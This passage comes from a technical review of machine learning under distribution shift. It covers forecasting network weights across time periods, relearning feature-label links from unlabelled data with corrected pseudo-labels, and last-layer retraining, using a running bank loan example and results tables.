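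What to forecast depends on whether a feature provides context or serves as an indicator. If it provides context, a bank needs to know how to interpret its existing features next year. For an indicator, the bank needs the new link between that feature and the label. The phrase "neural network attack" is an indicator because it makes some categories more likely than others. Xie and colleagues report their ablation only for rotated digits, so it is unclear which kind of feature produced the gains on the portraits and traffic images.

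### Evolving shortcuts

An indicator that changes over time may still be unreliable. He et al. argue this using the traffic camera example, where earlier methods tended to use daylight as a cue for detecting vehicles. Their method, SYNC, has a design similar to that of MISTS, with static features, dynamic features and a classifier that drifts, but it also filters both sets of features to keep those that appear to cause the label.

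The filter favours static features that are similar in cases with the same label from neighbouring periods and different in cases with other labels. It then keeps the dynamic features that best match the selected static ones among cases with the same label. The filter relies on the assumption that causes vary less within a class than shortcuts do, so a shortcut that stays equally regular within each class for several periods would also pass.

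He and colleagues tested SYNC on Circle, Sine, rotated digits and four natural datasets: portraits, traffic images, electricity records and the popularity of online news. The table below shows the results averaged across these datasets. The last column uses accuracy in each dataset's worst test period.

| Method | All seven datasets | Four natural datasets | Worst period, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
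| ERM | 63.9% | 72.8% | 51.9% |
| IRM | 62.1% | 70.3% | 52.7% |
| DRAIN | 65.2% | 72.6% | 54.8% |
| LSSAE | 69.7% | 74.1% | 56.2% |
| SYNC | 73.1% | 75.1% | 63.4% |

SYNC beat ERM by 9.2 points overall but by only 2.3 on natural data. On news popularity, SYNC's accuracy was 65.6%, compared with 65.9% for ERM.

Earlier forecasting methods offer little protection in the worst period. LSSAE is 4.3 points better than ERM there, mostly because ERM fell to 29.9% on the traffic images. On the other six datasets, LSSAE's average advantage is about one point. He and colleagues suggest that forecasts based on a fragile pattern get worse over long spans, while features that stay the same limit how far accuracy can fall. SYNC's worst-period improvement is large on Circle and Sine, but on each natural dataset it is at most 1.3 points better than the best competing method.

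It is also uncertain whether removing shortcuts explains SYNC's results. On rotated digits, the two filters together raised accuracy from 45.7% to 50.8%, but that dataset has no obvious shortcut, since each period contains ordinary digits at a new angle. The filters train the network to group cases with the same label, which could improve accuracy by itself. He and colleagues did not include MISTS in their comparison, so there is no direct test of whether SYNC or MISTS is better.

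### Forecasting the weights of larger networks

The older methods do not scale well. When Liu and colleagues ran LSSAE on larger image collections, it scored 55.7% on photographs of ten kinds of object, compared with 81.2% for ERM, and 48.7% on satellite images, compared with 59.8%. Forecasting weights directly is hard for a different reason, which is that there are so many values to forecast.

Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, tried to reduce that number with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the rest of a pretrained network stays fixed. Even for an adapter with 225,026 trainable weights, DRAIN needed about 116 million weights to model how the adapter's weights change.

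Temporal Experts Averaging, the method of Liu and colleagues, first trains one network on all the past periods, then fine-tunes it on each period in turn, from the latest to the earliest, to produce a series of "expert" networks. It uses principal component analysis to find the few directions in which the experts' weights differ most, and forecasts the next position along those directions. It then averages the experts' weights rather than generating weights from scratch, and experts closer to the forecast count more in the average.

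An average of experts can't fall outside the range of their weights. If the bank's experts had occupation weights of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, no average of them could reach 0.4. The method can therefore follow a trend only part of the way, but it also can't overshoot the past range if the trend stops.

Temporal Experts Averaging scored an average of 75.8% on the seven datasets, compared with 72.7% for ERM. To find out how much the order of the periods contributed, Liu and colleagues shuffled the training periods and repeated two of the tests:

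| Method | Portraits | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.5% | 59.8% |
| Experts from shuffled periods | 95.5% | 60.9% |
| Experts from ordered periods | 96.0% | 62.5% |

On the portraits, nearly all of the improvement remains when the order is shuffled, so it comes from fine-tuning and averaging several networks, not from forecasting. On the satellite images, the order accounts for more than half of a much smaller gain. But reversing the averaging weights, which favours the wrong experts, lowered overall accuracy to 70.1%, below that of ERM.

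LoTiC, the method of Cai and colleagues, does extrapolate. It writes the change to a network's weights at time t as

ΔW(t) = B·F(t)·A,

where A and B are the same in every period and only the small square matrix F(t) changes. For an 8-billion-parameter language model, this adds 6,144 trainable values to an adapter of about 4.7 million. In the main version of LoTiC, F(t) follows a rule that applies the same transformation at every step.

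This rule is ideal for one of the tests, in which two crescent-shaped groups of points turn by 18° each period. After training on 15 periods, LoTiC with the 8-billion-parameter model misclassified 0.9% of points over the next five periods, compared with 21.8% for ERM. Natural data was harder for LoTiC. The next table shows error rates, where "incremental" means ordinary fine-tuning on the periods in order, with no forecast.

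| Task and model size | ERM | Incremental | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, 0.3 billion | 12.5% | 10.9% | 6.1% |
| News headlines, 66 million | 29.2% | 29.1% | 28.4% |
| News headlines, 8 billion | 19.3% | 19.5% | 19.0% |
| Paper titles, 66 million | 54.1% | 56.9% | 51.8% |
| Paper titles, 8 billion | 43.5% | 41.8% | 42.6% |

On headlines, moving to the larger model reduced ERM's error by almost ten points, while LoTiC reduced it by a further 0.3. On paper titles, incremental fine-tuning did better than forecasting at that size. The larger model, LLaMA-3, came out in 2024, so its pretraining may have included text from 2016 to 2022, the years the test headlines and titles come from. If it did, the test periods were not entirely in the model's future. The portraits, where LoTiC halved ERM's error, are better evidence that forecasting can help on natural data.

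### How much history a forecast needs

More past periods make a trend easier to estimate, and a longer forecast horizon magnifies any error in the estimated slope. For example, suppose the occupation score's link strength falls by 0.2 a year and the bank's estimate for each year has an independent error with standard deviation 0.2. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in the predicted strength.

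| Forecast | Next year | Fifth year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's estimate, unchanged | 0.28 | 1.02 |
| Line through 3 years | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Line through 5 years | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Line through 10 years | 0.14 | 0.22 |

With only three years of data, the bank would predict next year's link better by keeping last year's estimate than by extrapolating the trend, but with five years of data, using the trend would improve the prediction.

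Forecasting a network with many changing weights requires more history or a simpler rule. Cai and colleagues showed this on the portraits with a smaller model. With the adapter constant over time, the error rate was 13.8%. Letting its larger matrices change from period to period raised the error rate to between 33.3% and 51.5%, while restricting the change to the small matrix F(t) reduced it to 9.3%. The choice of rule also mattered. A recurrent network that predicted F(t) had a 12.9% error rate, compared with 11.7% for incremental fine-tuning.

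The table of forecast errors assumes that the decline continues. If the link strength stops falling at 0.6, a bank that follows the line will use a weight of −0.4 in the fifth year and classify only 76.0% of loans correctly, fewer than with income alone.

Experiments also show that forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, MISTS averaged 77.9% accuracy in the first test period, 15.9 points above ERM's 62.0%. Averaged over all the test periods, its lead was 7.6 points. On Circle, MISTS fell from 88.7% in the first test period to an average of 62.7%. The portraits and traffic images did not follow this pattern because the first test period was unusually hard for every method.

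DRAIN's results depend heavily on the setting. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FreKoo++*, tested it on rotating crescents with evenly spaced periods, where the task was to predict the next one. Its error was 3.2%, compared with 22.4% for a model that ignored time. With irregular intervals and predictions further ahead, DRAIN's error was 53.2% and the other model's was 13.5%. Giving DRAIN the length of each interval reduced its error only to 46.2%. In that setting, DRAIN did worse than the model that ignored time on four of six datasets.

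FreKoo++ addresses both difficulties by describing how a network's weights change in continuous time as a sum of patterns, each with its own frequency and rate of growth or decay. The method extends the slow, lasting patterns to any date the user chooses and holds the short-lived ones at their last value. This can capture seasonal changes as well as steady trends.

Yu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the additional error from forecasting. If none of the patterns grows over time, the limit has the form

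constant + (time since the last training period) × (total error in the estimated frequencies and decay rates).

If some patterns grow, the limit can rise exponentially with the horizon. The derivation assumes that the best weights follow a sum of such patterns and that the patterns continue after training.

FreKoo++ had an error of 1.3% on the irregular crescents and 5.4% on irregularly dated portraits, compared with 8.6% on the portraits for the model that ignored time and 8.3% for IRM. It also reduced the error in predicting news popularity on evenly spaced data from 33.8% to 31.1%, whereas LSSAE and DRAIN increased it to more than 38%. These results suggest that forecasting can improve on ordinary training with natural data, but that a badly chosen forecasting model can do worse.

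### Abrupt reversal

Sine-C tests how methods handle abrupt change. Its labels reverse at the sixth of 24 periods and stay reversed. The training set contains the first twelve periods, so each method trains on five periods with the old labels and seven with the new ones. The experiment therefore measures how well a method discards outdated labels, not whether it can predict a reversal. The table compares Sine-C with Sine, which has no reversal.

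| Method | Sine, first test period | Sine-C, first test period | Sine, all test periods | Sine-C, all test periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.7% | 64.7% | 62.7% | 62.3% |
| IRM | 68.3% | 65.4% | 62.3% | 59.4% |
| DRAIN | 80.5% | 78.6% | 69.5% | 71.0% |
| LSSAE | 87.3% | 63.3% | 68.4% | 63.6% |
| MISTS | 95.2% | 84.0% | 78.2% | 70.1% |

The reversal hardly affected DRAIN, perhaps because it had seven periods to adapt its weights to the new labelling. LSSAE lost 24 points in the first test period and did slightly worse there than ERM. MISTS lost 11 points but was still the most accurate in that period. Over all the test periods, DRAIN was slightly ahead.

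It would be far worse if the two labels swapped after training. Every correct prediction would become a mistake, so a model with 95.2% accuracy would drop to 4.8%, and ERM would fall from 73.7% to 26.3%. Using only invariant features would not prevent this, because the swap reverses every feature's link to the label. The inputs themselves would look the same as before, so even a large sample of them would not reveal the change without labels from the new period.

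## Relearning the link from data in the new environment

Before the year begins, a bank has to forecast how occupation will relate to repayment. Once applications arrive, it can measure that link instead. Income's relation to repayment has not changed, so the bank can keep its income-based classifier and build on it, using the new data only to learn the occupation link.

Loan outcomes take years to arrive, but applications arrive at once. Under one strong assumption, the applications alone are enough.

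### Estimating a link without labels

In the loan model, the income and occupation scores are independent given the outcome, so any correlation between them across applicants comes from the outcome. Their covariance is μc·μt. The bank knows μc from past years, so it can divide the covariance by μc to get this year's link strength, μt, before anyone has repaid a loan. If applicants with high income scores now tend to have low occupation scores, the link has reversed.

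If the true link strength and the other parameters are all 1, this estimate has a typical error of 0.2 after 75 applications. The bank would need 25 loans with known outcomes to get the same precision.

Stable Feature Boosting, the method introduced in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, extends this idea to classifiers in general. It relies on pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions used in place of true labels:

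1. The invariant classifier gives every case in the new environment a probability of belonging to class 1, and this probability serves as the pseudo-label.
2. The same probabilities give an estimate of how often the pseudo-labels are right in each class.
3. A second classifier learns to predict the pseudo-labels from the non-invariant features alone.
4. A formula corrects the second classifier's output for errors in the pseudo-labels.
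5. Another formula combines the two classifiers' predictions.

The correction is easiest to follow if each pseudo-label is a random draw, so that a case with a probability of 0.75 gets the label 1 three times out of four. The algorithm uses the probabilities themselves, which have the same average and less noise. Let ε1 be the share of class-1 cases with pseudo-label 1, and ε0 the share of class-0 cases with pseudo-label 0. For non-invariant features u,

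P(label = 1 | u) = [P(pseudo-label = 1 | u) + ε0 − 1] / (ε0 + ε1 − 1).

In Colored MNIST, shape is right 75% of the time, so the invariant classifier gives each image a probability of 0.75 or 0.25. A pseudo-label drawn from these probabilities is right in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases. Suppose that 90% of the red images in the new environment belong to class 1. The share of red images with pseudo-label 1 is then 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.6. The errors in the pseudo-labels make colour look like a weak guide, but the formula recovers the true figure:

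(0.6 + 0.625 − 1) / (0.625 + 0.625 − 1) = 0.225 / 0.25 = 0.9.

Finding ε0 and ε1 doesn't require true labels. If the invariant classifier's probabilities are correct, ε1 is the average of their squares divided by their average, which here is 0.3125/0.5 = 0.625.

A classifier that learns from a 75% accurate one can therefore become 90% accurate. A weaker invariant classifier only increases the amount of data needed. In this example, estimating the 0.9 from unlabelled images takes about nine times as many images as estimating it from labelled ones. If shape carried no information about the label, ε0 + ε1 would equal 1 and the formula would divide by zero.

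Many other methods use the more likely label for each case as its pseudo-label. When defaults are rare, that label may be repayment for every borrower, and a method can't learn how occupation relates to default from pseudo-labels that are all the same.

The rule for combining the two predictions is

log-odds given all features = log-odds given the invariant features + log-odds given the others − log-odds of the overall rate.

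Subtracting the last term prevents the overall rate from being counted twice. If 80% of borrowers repay and neither feature helps predict whether a particular applicant will, both classifiers give a probability of 80%. Adding their log-odds without the subtraction would give 94%. For a red image whose shape suggests class 1, the rule gives odds of 3 × 9 = 27 to 1, or 96%. If the shape suggests class 0, the odds of class 1 are 9/3 = 3 to 1, so the classifier still predicts class 1, as the colour suggests.

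The second classifier has to learn from the non-invariant features alone. Training the combined prediction to match the pseudo-labels would teach it to ignore colour, because the pseudo-labels come from shape.

### Why the features must be independent given the label

The correction assumes that, within each class, pseudo-labels are equally reliable for red and green images. This is true if shape and colour are independent given the label. The researchers proved that the combined classifier approaches the best possible one as the amount of unlabelled data grows, provided that this independence holds and the invariant classifier's probabilities are correct and informative.

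Without independence, recovering the link can be impossible. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* gives an example that can be adapted to loans. Half of all applicants have a high income, and half of each income group are teachers. In one year, only high-income teachers repay, while in another, only high-income non-teachers do.

In both years, half of the high-income borrowers repay and none of the others do, so the link between income and repayment is invariant. The applications also look identical, so no method can tell the two years apart without some repayment outcomes. But among high-income borrowers, teachers repay in one year and default in the other. Stable Feature Boosting would find no relation between occupation and the pseudo-labels, so it would ignore occupation. This would do no harm, but it would miss a feature that, together with income, determines the outcome exactly.

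Dependence between features can also reduce accuracy. Suppose the random parts of the two scores in the loan model have a correlation of 0.5, so people with high income scores tend to have high occupation scores whether or not they repay. If occupation is no longer linked to repayment, the covariance of the scores is still 0.5. A bank that attributes this covariance to repayment will give occupation half the weight of income, and its accuracy will be 77.5%, compared with 84.1% for income alone. The bank could measure the extra covariance among past borrowers with the same outcome and subtract it, but it would have to assume that this covariance stays constant.

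This method also requires the link between income and repayment to stay the same. In the earlier example, a recession raises the default rate from 20% to 40%. If the bank applies its old probabilities to the new applications, it will estimate a default rate of about 21%. Its pseudo-labels will barely reflect the recession, and the correction for occupation will use the wrong figures. If the link between income and repayment reversed, the bank would learn the link between occupation and repayment backwards.

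### Results without labels

During training, Stable Feature Boosting uses IRM's penalty to find the invariant features. A second penalty encourages the non-invariant features to be independent of the invariant ones given the label. After training, the method calibrates the invariant classifier by rescaling its probabilities to match observed frequencies.

Colored MNIST is designed so that colour and shape are independent given the label. On this dataset, Stable Feature Boosting's test accuracy was 70.6% before it adapted to the test images and 88.1% afterwards. IRM scored 69.7%, and a model trained on labelled test images scored 89.9%. Nearly all of Stable Feature Boosting's advantage over IRM therefore came from relearning how colour relates to the label.

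The researchers also varied how often colour matched the label in the test images. The next table includes a simpler method that retrains the whole IRM network on its own pseudo-labels without correction.

| Test images with matching colour | ERM | IRM | IRM retrained on pseudo-labels | Stable Feature Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.5% | 70.3% | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| 70% | 70.6% | 70.2% | 68.7% | 71.0% |
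| 50% | 52.5% | 69.9% | 63.5% | 69.2% |
| 30% | 34.7% | 69.7% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| 10% | 16.4% | 69.6% | 87.2% | 88.7% |

The simpler method does almost as well as Stable Feature Boosting when colour is strongly correlated with the label, whether positively or negatively. But when colour is uninformative, retraining lowers IRM's accuracy by more than six points, while Stable Feature Boosting stays within a point of the original IRM model.

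One round of adaptation without the correction or calibration gave 78.0% on the standard test. The correction raised this to 83.4%, and calibrating the invariant classifier as well raised it to 84.9%. Repeating the procedure with the improved predictions as new pseudo-labels gave 88.7% after five rounds, although the proof doesn't cover repeated rounds.

Although the adaptation step used no test labels, the results still depended on some. The researchers used test accuracy to choose settings such as the strength of the invariance penalty, as in the original Colored MNIST experiment.

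The gains were smaller on more realistic data. PACS contains images of seven kinds of object in four styles. Each PACS row below gives the accuracy on one style after training on the other three. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours.

| Data | ERM | IRM | Stable Feature Boosting, before adapting | After adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, inputs independent given the label | 9.9% | 74.9% | 74.7% | 89.2% |
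| Synthetic, inputs dependent | 11.6% | 69.6% | 74.9% | 88.6% |
| PACS, photographs | 93.0% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| PACS, art | 79.3% | 78.7% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| PACS, cartoons | 74.3% | 75.4% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| PACS, sketches | 65.4% | 65.6% | 69.7% | 71.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 89.8% | 90.3% |

Adapting raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.9 points on PACS but made no clear difference on Camelyon17. The researchers expect their method to help only where enforcing invariance already improves accuracy, and on Camelyon17 IRM did no better than ERM. Tuning made a much larger difference there, as a lower learning rate and earlier stopping raised the accuracy of both ERM and IRM from about 70% to about 90%.

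The method works on the second synthetic dataset even though the raw inputs violate the independence assumption. The researchers suggest that a weaker condition may be enough, but a simpler explanation is that the assumption may still hold for the features the network learned. All the variables in this dataset are 0 or 1, and the non-invariant input is 1 when exactly one of the invariant input and a noisy copy of the label is 1. A network that sees both inputs can therefore recover the noisy copy, which is independent of the invariant input given the label. PACS is better evidence that the method tolerates some dependence, since nobody designed its images to satisfy the assumption.

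### Recent work on pseudo-labels

Test-time adaptation means updating a model on the data it receives after deployment. *Learning with Calibration* (2025) describes several common forms that need no labels. Some make the model's predictions more confident, some match the distribution of its features to the new data, and some train it on pseudo-labels.

A model that relies on a shortcut can reinforce its own mistakes when it is retrained on its own pseudo-labels. When colour matched the label in 10% of the Colored MNIST test images, retraining the whole ERM network this way lowered its accuracy from 16.4% to 9.9%. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2025) warn in *DCFS* that such errors accumulate when a model adapts continually. Their method separates features related to an image's content from those related to its environment, and keeps the predictions from each set of features consistent with those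 from the full set.

*Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) proposes reducing the influence of non-causal features at test time and using the adjusted predictions as pseudo-labels. This could make the pseudo-labels more reliable where a shortcut has failed. Stable Feature Boosting instead relearns the shortcut's new link to the label so that it can use the shortcut.

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) proposes a method that minimises worst-case risk over a set of plausible new environments. With very little unlabelled data, the method improved on ERM's accuracy by 38.9% on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading guide to the type of bird, and by 6.6% on a version of Colored MNIST. A cautious method makes sense when data is this scarce, because a few cases give only a rough estimate of any new link.

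The pseudo-labels can also come from outside the model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes methods that use large pretrained models as teachers. The correction formula suggests that such a teacher need not be very accurate, but that within each class its errors should be unrelated to the features whose link to the label the method relearns.

### Fitting only the part that changes

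Labels from the new environment remove the need to assume conditional independence, but few are available at first. In the loan model, a few are enough if the bank keeps its weight for income and estimates only the link strength of occupation. With 25 loans whose outcomes are known, the typical error in that estimate is 0.2. If the true strength is 1 and the bank estimates 0.8, its accuracy is 92.0%, almost the best possible. If the link has vanished and the bank estimates 0.2, its accuracy is 83.7%, about half a percentage point lower than with income alone.

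Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2024), in *Invariant Subspace Decomposition*, extend this approach to linear models with many features. At time t, the label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise, and the list of weights γ_t can change. The method writes it as

γ_t = β + δ_t,

where β is the same at all times and δ_t varies. It estimates β from the whole history, then fits δ_t to whatever β leaves unexplained in a short window of recent data.

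The fixed part need not correspond to any single feature. For example, suppose that

y = (1 + c)·x1 + (1 − c)·x2 + noise,

where c changes over time. Neither feature has a constant weight, but the equation can also be written as (x1 + x2) + c·(x1 − x2) + noise. The sum x1 + x2 always has a weight of 1, so only c needs new data. If x1 and x2 have equal variances, their sum and difference are uncorrelated, which allows the method to fit the two parts separately.

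To find such combinations, the method divides the history into windows and measures how the features vary together in each one. It searches for a rotation that splits the features into groups that are uncorrelated with each other in every window. It then checks which groups have constant weights. The directions in those groups form the invariant subspace, and the rest form the residual subspace. Lazzaretto and colleagues have to assume that this division will still hold in the future.

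Fitting fewer dimensions takes fewer labels because every weight estimated from noisy data adds its own error. With p weights and m recent cases, the expected squared error from estimating the weights is roughly proportional to p/m. If the method already knows the two subspaces and has n historical cases, the error is roughly proportional to

(fixed dimensions)/n + (changing dimensions)/m.

With ten features, 6,000 historical cases and 20 recent ones, refitting every weight on the recent cases gives a ratio of weights to cases of 10/20 = 0.5. If seven dimensions stay fixed and only the other three are refitted, the ratios for the two parts add up to 7/6,000 + 3/20, or about 0.15. The three changing dimensions can also be fitted to as few as four recent cases, whereas ordinary least squares on all ten features needs at least ten.

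In simulations with these dimensions, Lazzaretto and colleagues found that their method had lower errors than refitting everything when the recent window was short. With 100 recent cases, the two did about equally well. The method needs a long history because it can misidentify which directions are fixed and which change when data are scarce. When the researchers supplied the true subspaces, the method always did better than refitting everything.

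Their real data came from a light tunnel, a laboratory device in which a sensor measures light from three sources. The main source shines through two polarising filters, and the angle between them changes over time, altering how strongly that source affects the sensor. The other two sources are LEDs placed beyond the filters. The researchers fitted models to 7,000 measurements and tested them on the next 1,000, when the angle was much smaller. The table gives the share of the variance in the sensor's readings that each model explained. A negative value means the model did worse than predicting the average.

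| Model fitted to the historical data | Historical data | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed part only | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Best worst-case fit to past periods | 0.48 | −2.19 |
| Least squares | 0.56 | −10.70 |

The least-squares model's squared error on the later data was almost 12 times that of predicting the average. The fixed part was safe but nearly useless, because most of the variation came from the main source. Adding a residual part fitted to the latest eight measurements explained more variance than any alternative tested, but only slightly more than refitting all three weights, because the fixed part covered just one of the three dimensions.

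Lazzaretto and colleagues also proved that when no recent labels are available, using β alone gives the best worst-case performance over all possible values of the changing part. This minimax argument for using only the invariant part therefore applies before any labels arrive from a new environment, and it weakens as they accumulate.

### Choosing a feature set with a few labels

A few labels can also help when it is unclear which features are still reliable. In Kostin and colleagues' skin cancer example, doctors may not know whether a second symptom appears in the same way in both patient populations. They can use plentiful data from the old population to train one model on the causes of the disease alone and another on the causes plus that symptom. A small labelled sample from the new population can help them choose between the two models. Zuo and Wang make a similar choice from unlabelled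 data.

Kostin and colleagues studied how many labels it takes to relearn the link in linear regression. Their procedure trains a fresh model on half of the new labels, then keeps only the old models whose predictions are close to the fresh model's. If none are close, it returns the fresh model, to avoid relying on old data that no longer apply. Otherwise, it uses the other half of the labels to combine the remaining models and repeatedly reject those far from the combination.

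The number of labels needed to identify the best candidate depends on the margin, the difference in error between it and the others in the new environment. Ignoring constants, picking the candidate with the lowest error on n labelled cases may require a margin of 1/√n, while the proposed procedure needs only about 1/n. With 100 labels, those margins are 0.1 and 0.01. No algorithm can reliably find the better of two candidates when the margin is much smaller than 1/n, although choosing the wrong one then adds little error. Large shifts tend to produce large margins, so knowledge of causes is most useful when the environment has changed a lot.

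These results measure success by error in one particular new environment. Once some labels from that environment are available, a model trained on them becomes an alternative to an invariant model, and a guarantee that covers every other possible environment may not justify the accuracy lost in this one.

### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining is a simple way to relearn a link in a neural network. Engineers train the network in the ordinary way, then replace its final linear layer and train only the replacement on new labelled data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues explain in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) that this works if the network has learned both the reliable and the spurious features during ordinary training but its final layer relies too heavily on the spurious ones.

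Researchers mostly use the technique to reduce reliance on a shortcut. In a version called deep feature reweighting, they retrain the layer on data in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common. In Waterbirds, for example, that means as many waterbirds on land as on water. The shortcut then gives no information about the label, so the new layer tends to give it little weight.

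Earlier work had found that retraining helped the worst-served group even when the held-out data seemed as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues found that these gains came mainly from better balance in the held-out data, sometimes created indirectly by balancing the classes or giving more weight to examples the network got wrong. When the held-out data had the same balance as the training data, retraining did not improve on ERM. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that the network treats held-out examples differently from those it trained on.

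The finding also suggests a way to handle drift, which is to retrain the last layer on recent loans. If the retraining data determine how that layer weights a shortcut, the layer should then reflect the current link between occupation and default. Retraining takes more labels than estimating the strength of that one link, because the layer has a weight for every feature the network has learned.

Relearning the link also requires a representation that still contains the occupation information. If IRM succeeds, its representation no longer contains the non-invariant features, so retraining the last layer cannot make use of them, however much new data is available. Stable Feature Boosting avoids this problem by learning both kinds of feature and keeping them separate. A bank that expects new labels should therefore keep its occupation features, even if it gives them no weight at first.

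### Waiting for outcomes

Labels often arrive late. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026) describes this problem in sintering, an industrial process that heats ore into lumps. Checking quality takes time, so new measurements usually have no quality labels yet and the model can't learn from them immediately. The proposed method makes up for the missing labels with older samples whose distribution matches current conditions and with slightly altered copies of labelled samples. But in forecasting, the true values become known as time passes, and *Learning with Calibration* uses them to adjust its model during deployment.

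The wait is longer for loans. Suppose a loan takes three years to resolve and the link strength of occupation falls by 0.2 a year. If the latest outcomes give a strength of 1, the true strength for today's applicants is 0.4. At that strength, a classifier that gives occupation a weight of 1 does slightly worse than one that uses income alone. Collecting more outcomes does not shorten the delay, because they still describe applicants from three years ago.

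The bank can correct for the delay by extending the trend, or it can use today's applications. If the scores are independent given the outcome, their covariance will already have fallen from 1 to 0.4. Even if the bank doesn't trust that assumption enough to set the weight from the covariance, such a large fall is a reason to check whether the old weight is still right.
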